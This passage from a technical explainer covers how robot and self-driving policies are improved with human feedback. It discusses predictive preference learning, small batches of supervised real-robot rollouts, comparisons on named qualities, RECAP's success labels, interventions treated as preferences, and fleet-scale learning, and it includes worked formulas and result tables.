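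PPL makes rollouts safer but does not eliminate them, since the learner controlled 71% of the steps in the experiment with people. The supervisor also has little time to react, because the forecast covers only one second, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres. All the experiments took place in simulation, where the forecast can be exact. For real cars, Cai and colleagues propose a simple formula that predicts the car's own movement and treats all other traffic as stationary. It worked almost as well in their tests, with a success rate of 78%, but with it a supervisor would get no warning of a pedestrian who is about to step into the road.

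### Reactions that no recording contains

Neither recordings nor plans show how the world would have responded to behaviour that never happened. Suppose a logged scene shows a car waiting behind a cyclist while a van approaches in the opposite lane, and the planner proposes to overtake. In the log, the van kept its speed and the cyclist rode straight on, but the car stayed behind. If the car had pulled out, the van's driver might have braked, or the cyclist might have swerved in surprise.

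A replay of the log can therefore make a plan look more dangerous or safer than it is. It may show a collision that the van's driver would have prevented, or a smooth overtaking manoeuvre that would have knocked the cyclist over. More annotators would not help, because they would all see the same recorded movements. This is a particular problem for a method like TrajHF. In one of its examples, the planner uses the opposite lane to pass vulnerable road users, and whether that is acceptable depends on what other road users do next.

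The knife recordings lack the material's response rather than other people's. If the operator never held the blade at a steep angle, no recording shows whether it would slip. An expert can say that a steep cut looks risky, but the reward model has no example of one to learn from. A learned simulator can predict the result, though only from the same recordings.

The problem is smaller when the new behaviour differs only slightly from what was recorded. In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the quarter of a planner's proposed paths closest to the human driver's and sort them into desirable and undesirable ones. The recorded traffic is more likely to be a fair guide to what would have happened on those paths. But the preferences then contain no information about bolder manoeuvres, such as overtaking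 where the human driver waited.

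## Small batches of supervised rollouts on real robots

Engineers can run a policy on a real robot to see how a real plate or pair of shorts responds. They can limit the cost and danger by starting with a policy that already does the task fairly well and running it in a few batches with a person present.

### Clone, run, label, retrain

Engineers clone a policy from demonstrations and run it on the robot for a batch of perhaps a hundred rollouts. People then label the rollouts, for example by comparing pairs or marking each one as a success or a failure. The engineers add the rollouts to the demonstrations, retrain the policy on the whole collection and run the next batch. *DeformPAM* (2024), an early version for deformable objects, cloned a policy from a few demonstrations, ran it on real robots and collected human preferences about the policy's predicted actions.

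In Christiano and colleagues' simulations, the reinforcement learning algorithm needed many times more behaviour than people watched. In the small-batch loop, people judge the same rollouts that improve the policy, so the robot needs no others until the final test.

One common way to learn from a fixed batch is to give the policy the label as an extra input. Suppose that an arm folding a shirt grips the sleeve by the hem in 20% of its rollouts and by the middle in 80%. Gripping the hem leads to a neat fold 90% of the time, and gripping the middle 10% of the time. The engineers train the policy to reproduce what the robot did in each rollout, given the label "neat" or "untidy". Among the neat folds, the share that began at the hem is:

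0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

A policy that receives the input "neat" will therefore grip the hem 69% of the time. If the robot makes a second batch of the same size and the engineers retrain on both batches, the share rises to 88%. But if the first policy never grips the hem, no label will make the next one do so. Because the robot mostly repeats things it has already done, the method is relatively safe, but it also needs reasonable demonstrations to start from.

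### Comparing runs on named qualities

Torne and colleagues' Freeform Preference Learning is the most direct test of human comparisons in such a loop. They gave one Franka arm with two cameras four tasks: folding a pair of shorts three times, moving toast from a tray to a plate, laying a table with two plates, cutlery and a cup, and putting a cube into one of three bowls.

Annotators compared complete runs on several named qualities, such as speed or carefulness, instead of giving one overall verdict. For the toast task, they named the qualities themselves. They compared 295 pairs of runs and made about 1,477 judgments using 41 labels, most of which concerned plating, hygiene or speed.

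| Task | Demonstrations | Rollouts | Pairs compared | Qualities used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate the toast | 148 | 128 | 295 | 5 |
| Lay the table | 100 | 270 | 325 | 5 |
| Fold the shorts | 138 | 130 | 239 | 10 |
| Cube into a bowl | none listed | 400 | 250 | 3 |

The rollout counts are totals over all rounds. If each attempt took 94 seconds, as in the cable-routing session described earlier, the rollouts would take between three and ten hours per task.

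Asking about several qualities saves robot time, since one pair of runs yields about five judgments. It also saves annotators some time per judgment, because they watch the videos only once. Each judgment took them a little over half as long as an overall verdict, so a pair with five judgments took roughly 2.7 times as long as a pair with one overall verdict, but needed no extra robot runs.

The team uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a single reward model to all these judgments. The model takes a video of a run and the name of a quality, and scores the run on that quality. The team then converts each score into the number of standard deviations above or below the average run and writes it into the policy's instruction. A toast run might be labeled "speed: 0.5, hygiene: -2.1", meaning that it was a little faster than average and much less hygienic, perhaps because the gripper touched the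 toast. The policy learns to reproduce each run given its scores. When the robot is at work, the engineers enter high scores for all the qualities they want.

The team compared this with four other methods, using about 20 test runs per method and task:

| Success rate | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
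| Cloning demonstrations and successful rollouts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall verdict per pair, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| One overall verdict per pair, many more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Named qualities | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

Named qualities beat the next best method by 38 percentage points on average, or 33 without the cube task. That task tests whether a person can choose which of three bowls the finished policy uses. An overall score gives no way to specify a bowl, and guessing would succeed a third of the time. The toast result (14 successes against 6 for the next best method) is unlikely to be due to chance, but the shorts result (11 against 6) could be.

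Single overall preferences, as used by Christiano and colleagues, worked little better than plain cloning. On the toast task, the robot failed all 20 test runs after training on 295 overall preferences and succeeded twice after training on 1,492. Torne and colleagues think this is because a single preference can be ambiguous, for instance when the robot handles the toast with its fingers in one run and drops it from the spatula in the other. All three preference methods trained the policy in the same way, so the form of the feedback probably explains most of the difference.

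Overall preferences did much better in simulation. In a task where the robot had to put two objects into the right boxes in the right order without dropping them, they gave success rates of 73% and 79%, compared with 84% for named qualities. Cloning and methods based on success labels reached only 4–17%, because few of the recordings showed complete success. Comparisons can be informative even when both runs fail, provided people can tell which run came closer to success.

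In a second simulated task, which bears on the speed that policies inherit from demonstrators, the robot had to place a nut on the right-hand of two pegs. The recordings included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. Training with named qualities produced a policy that used the right peg and combined it with the speed of the fast left-peg recordings, taking about 253 steps compared with 348 for cloning. Training with overall preferences did not produce this improvement.

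These experiments show that a few hundred rollouts can be enough for comparisons to improve a real robot. Torne and colleagues did not test what operators would have achieved by recording more demonstrations in the same time, so comparisons may not be the best use of those hours.

### Success labels instead of comparisons

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, used a similar loop for longer tasks. Its method, RECAP, labels each run a success or failure instead of using comparisons. Raters check the run against several quality criteria, and the team combines the results into that one label. An operator may also take over during a run to correct the robot.

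The team uses the labels to train a value function, a network that looks at the current camera images and predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds. Failed runs count as extremely long. The value function then shows which moments in a run went well:

advantage = steps expected before − steps expected after − steps taken

Suppose the robot is making espresso and the network predicts that 600 steps remain. One second later, after 50 steps, it predicts 520. The advantage is 600 − 520 − 50 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the prediction had fallen only to 580, the advantage would be −30. Moments with an advantage above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on all of them and receives the positive text when it runs the robot.

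The threshold usually marks about 40% of the rollout data as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues marked only about 10%, because cloning careful demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy. The robot could speed up by imitating only its fastest moments, without anyone demonstrating a faster fold.

The number of runs varied with the task. The figures for T-shirts and boxes are per round, with two rounds each:

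| Task | Runs without corrections | Runs with corrections | Share with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | 39% |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 | 360 | 38% |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | 51% |

The human share for the boxes may be higher, because the paper's main text describes the 600 runs as autonomous but its appendix calls them demonstrations.

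Even these modest numbers of runs take many robot hours because the tasks are long. A T-shirt run lasts at most 200 seconds, so 300 runs take up to 17 robot hours, or about four hours on each of the four robots. A box run can last ten minutes, so one round of 960 runs takes up to 160 robot hours, or 53 hours on each of three robots.

Practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour for varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on most tasks, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours. With T-shirts, the first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice its starting value after the second.

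Amin and colleagues also tested whether RECAP could remove one mistake, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 runs each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this required no corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction runs for the experiment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the success labels alone.

The results depended on how the team reused its data. A policy trained on the same T-shirt data with a variant of proximal policy optimisation performed much worse than one trained with RECAP. This on-policy algorithm needs fresh rollouts every few updates, which were impractical for the team to collect. RECAP also avoids gradual drift by restarting each round from the original pretrained model and training it on all the data collected so far.

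RECAP's rollouts supplemented the tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from which that pretrained model had learned. *Robo-ValueRL* (Xia, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also used demonstrations, combining 240 hours of them with more than 3,000 rollouts with human help to reach success rates of 86% at inserting a chip and 84% at taking blocks apart.

Engineers cannot tell from RECAP's results whether comparisons would have worked better or worse than success labels. On the real arm, Torne and colleagues' named qualities worked better than cloning successful rollouts, which is a simpler use of success labels. They tested a method modelled on RECAP only in simulation, where it succeeded 17% of the time on the task with two boxes. That method had no large pretrained value function and few successes to learn from, so its result is weak evidence of how RECAP itself would compare.

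### When a person takes over

An intervention prevents harm and also supplies training data. HG-DAgger uses only the corrective actions, whereas RECAP also learns from the rest of the run, partly because Amin and colleagues consider corrections an imperfect source of data. They call an intervention "a disruptive event" and note that even experts don't correct robots consistently. Corrections also do little to improve subtler qualities such as overall speed. Once the T-shirt robot was nearly as fast as an expert, people found it hard to correct at all.

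Dong and colleagues measured how much a robot can gain by learning from more than corrections. Their method, EXPO-FT, starts with a vision-language-action model (VLA) that succeeds at least about 40% of the time. The VLA proposes several actions, a small network makes a limited adjustment to each, and a third network picks the action with the best predicted outcome. The operator intervened most at the beginning and no longer needed to by the end.

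After an average of 19 minutes of robot data per task, EXPO-FT succeeded in all 30 test runs on each of eight tasks. A perfect score over 30 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of 90% on any one task. HG-DAgger averaged 22.1 successes out of 30 and plain cloning 20.5. The difference was greatest for quick movements. When the robot had to strike a pool ball into a pocket, HG-DAgger reduced successes from 23 to 14, because the stroke ends so quickly that a person has little chance to correct it.

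Most of EXPO-FT's feedback came from hand-written rules that detected success, for instance by counting candy-coloured pixels in a scoop. EXPO-FT is therefore strong evidence that short supervised practice works, but not that training from human comparisons does.

An intervention can serve as a comparison. In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a person uses a six-axis controller to take control of a Franka arm. At each moment of the intervention, the system records the person's action as preferred and the policy's proposed action as rejected. The robot carries out only the preferred action, so the rejected one takes no robot time and does no damage. Predictive Preference Learning applied the same idea to a simulated car.

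For each recorded pair, training reduces the following quantity:

g × (distance from the preferred action − distance from the rejected action)

The policy's new action therefore moves towards what the person did and away from what the policy had proposed. The weight g depends on the situation. In situations where a person has intervened, its target is:

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(value of the person's action − value of the policy's current action)))

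If a learned critic estimates the value of the person's action at 0.8 and the policy's at 0.3, g is 0.62. If the policy improves until its action is worth 1.0, g falls to 0.45, and the old correction has less influence. This is useful because a person's correction may be safe without being the best way to do the task. In situations where nobody made a correction, training pushes g towards zero so that the policy doesn't apply one.

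Mo and colleagues tested the method on three tasks and compared it with HG-DAgger and four other methods. The table includes HG-DAgger and the strongest of the others, SILRI, which trains a second policy to imitate the interventions:

| Success rate | HG-DAgger | SILRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 66% | 68% |

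The bell task shows what comparisons add to a success label. The robot has to press the bell from above, because a sideways movement can tip it over. A policy trained without preferences reached the bell quickly but often moved sideways close to it. A success label that records only whether the bell rang does not penalise this risk, but a person can penalise it by repeatedly lifting the arm away.

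The quality of corrections also matters less when they are treated as comparisons. In another test with the sandbag, people moved the arm to safety without helping it towards its goal. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. A retreat is a poor action to copy, but it still shows that the action the policy proposed was worse.

These comparisons were not enough by themselves. When the team removed the part of the training that used the success reward, the robot pressed the bell only 34% of the time. The preferences covered only the moments when a person had taken over, so the policy had little information about how to finish the task. The results therefore support using comparisons in addition to a success label, at least when the comparisons come from interventions.

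All these methods need somebody to watch the robot closely. In one round of RECAP's box assembly, the 360 runs with corrections could take up to 60 hours of an expert operator's time, even if each correction lasted only a few seconds. Mo and colleagues found that interventions became less frequent during training, but the operator still had to be ready for the next one. Comparisons of finished runs are easier to schedule because annotators can watch the video the next day and pause it, but they can't prevent an accident during the run.

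### Learning across a fleet

Several robots can share one policy and pool their rollouts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained a VLA this way on 16 two-armed robots. The eight tasks, some of which took three to five minutes, included restocking groceries and making tea, cocktails and juice. The policy learned first from existing recordings and then from the robots' own runs, with success labels and optional human interventions. It reached an average success rate of 95%.

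Training on the real robots typically took "only a few hours". If this means elapsed time, three hours with 16 robots would amount to 48 robot hours. The robots pool their experience, so the fleet also encounters rare failures sooner than a single robot would. The team's value function predicts a range of possible outcomes for each action, so a promising action that has rarely worked so far is not hidden by an average.

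*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger experiment with up to 96 robots. Its method, Collective Experience Learning, also starts with demonstrations and human corrections. After that, people only label each run as a success or a failure and reset the scene.

The method uses failed runs to choose which parts of successful runs to train on more often. If a robot drops a phone while putting it in its box, for example, the program takes up to three seconds of video and joint positions from just before the end of the run and searches the fleet's successful runs for similar moments. It usually selects the ten best matches, adds a second of movement on either side, and trains the policy on those segments more often. The policy learns from what other robots did in a similar position and never imitates the failed run.

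The team tested the policies on two robots that had not contributed any training data, with 120 runs per task. Success rates on the five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. For packing a phone, a task with several stages, the rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. According to Le Fil Robotique's trade-press report *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026), a fleet of 16 robots reached 86.7% with the same training time. The 96-robot fleet collected about six times as much experience in that time, so the comparison shows that more rollouts help, but not that the larger fleet learns more per robot hour.

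With 96 robots, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours for each robot. The other robots kept working, and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. Le Fil Robotique reports 30 faults, which at that rate suggests about 11 hours of operation, or just over 1,000 robot hours.

People still had to reset and label each of the fleet's 9,834 runs. At ten seconds per run, as in the table-top tests described earlier, this would have taken them about 27 hours. The work requires much less skill than operating a robot remotely.

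Neither of these fleets learned from human comparisons, so their success rates are not evidence that such feedback works. They show that robots can supply many fresh rollouts without a matching number of demonstrations, and people could compare those same rollouts. The case for using comparisons gets stronger as the policy improves. When 98.3% of runs succeed, a success label provides only about 0.12 bits on average, because people can nearly always guess it in advance. A comparison between two successful runs, such as which phone was packed more neatly, can provide up to one bit. Torne and colleagues' annotators compared 295 pairs of toast runs with only 128 robot rollouts, so a fleet with thousands of recorded runs could supply pairs without new rollouts.
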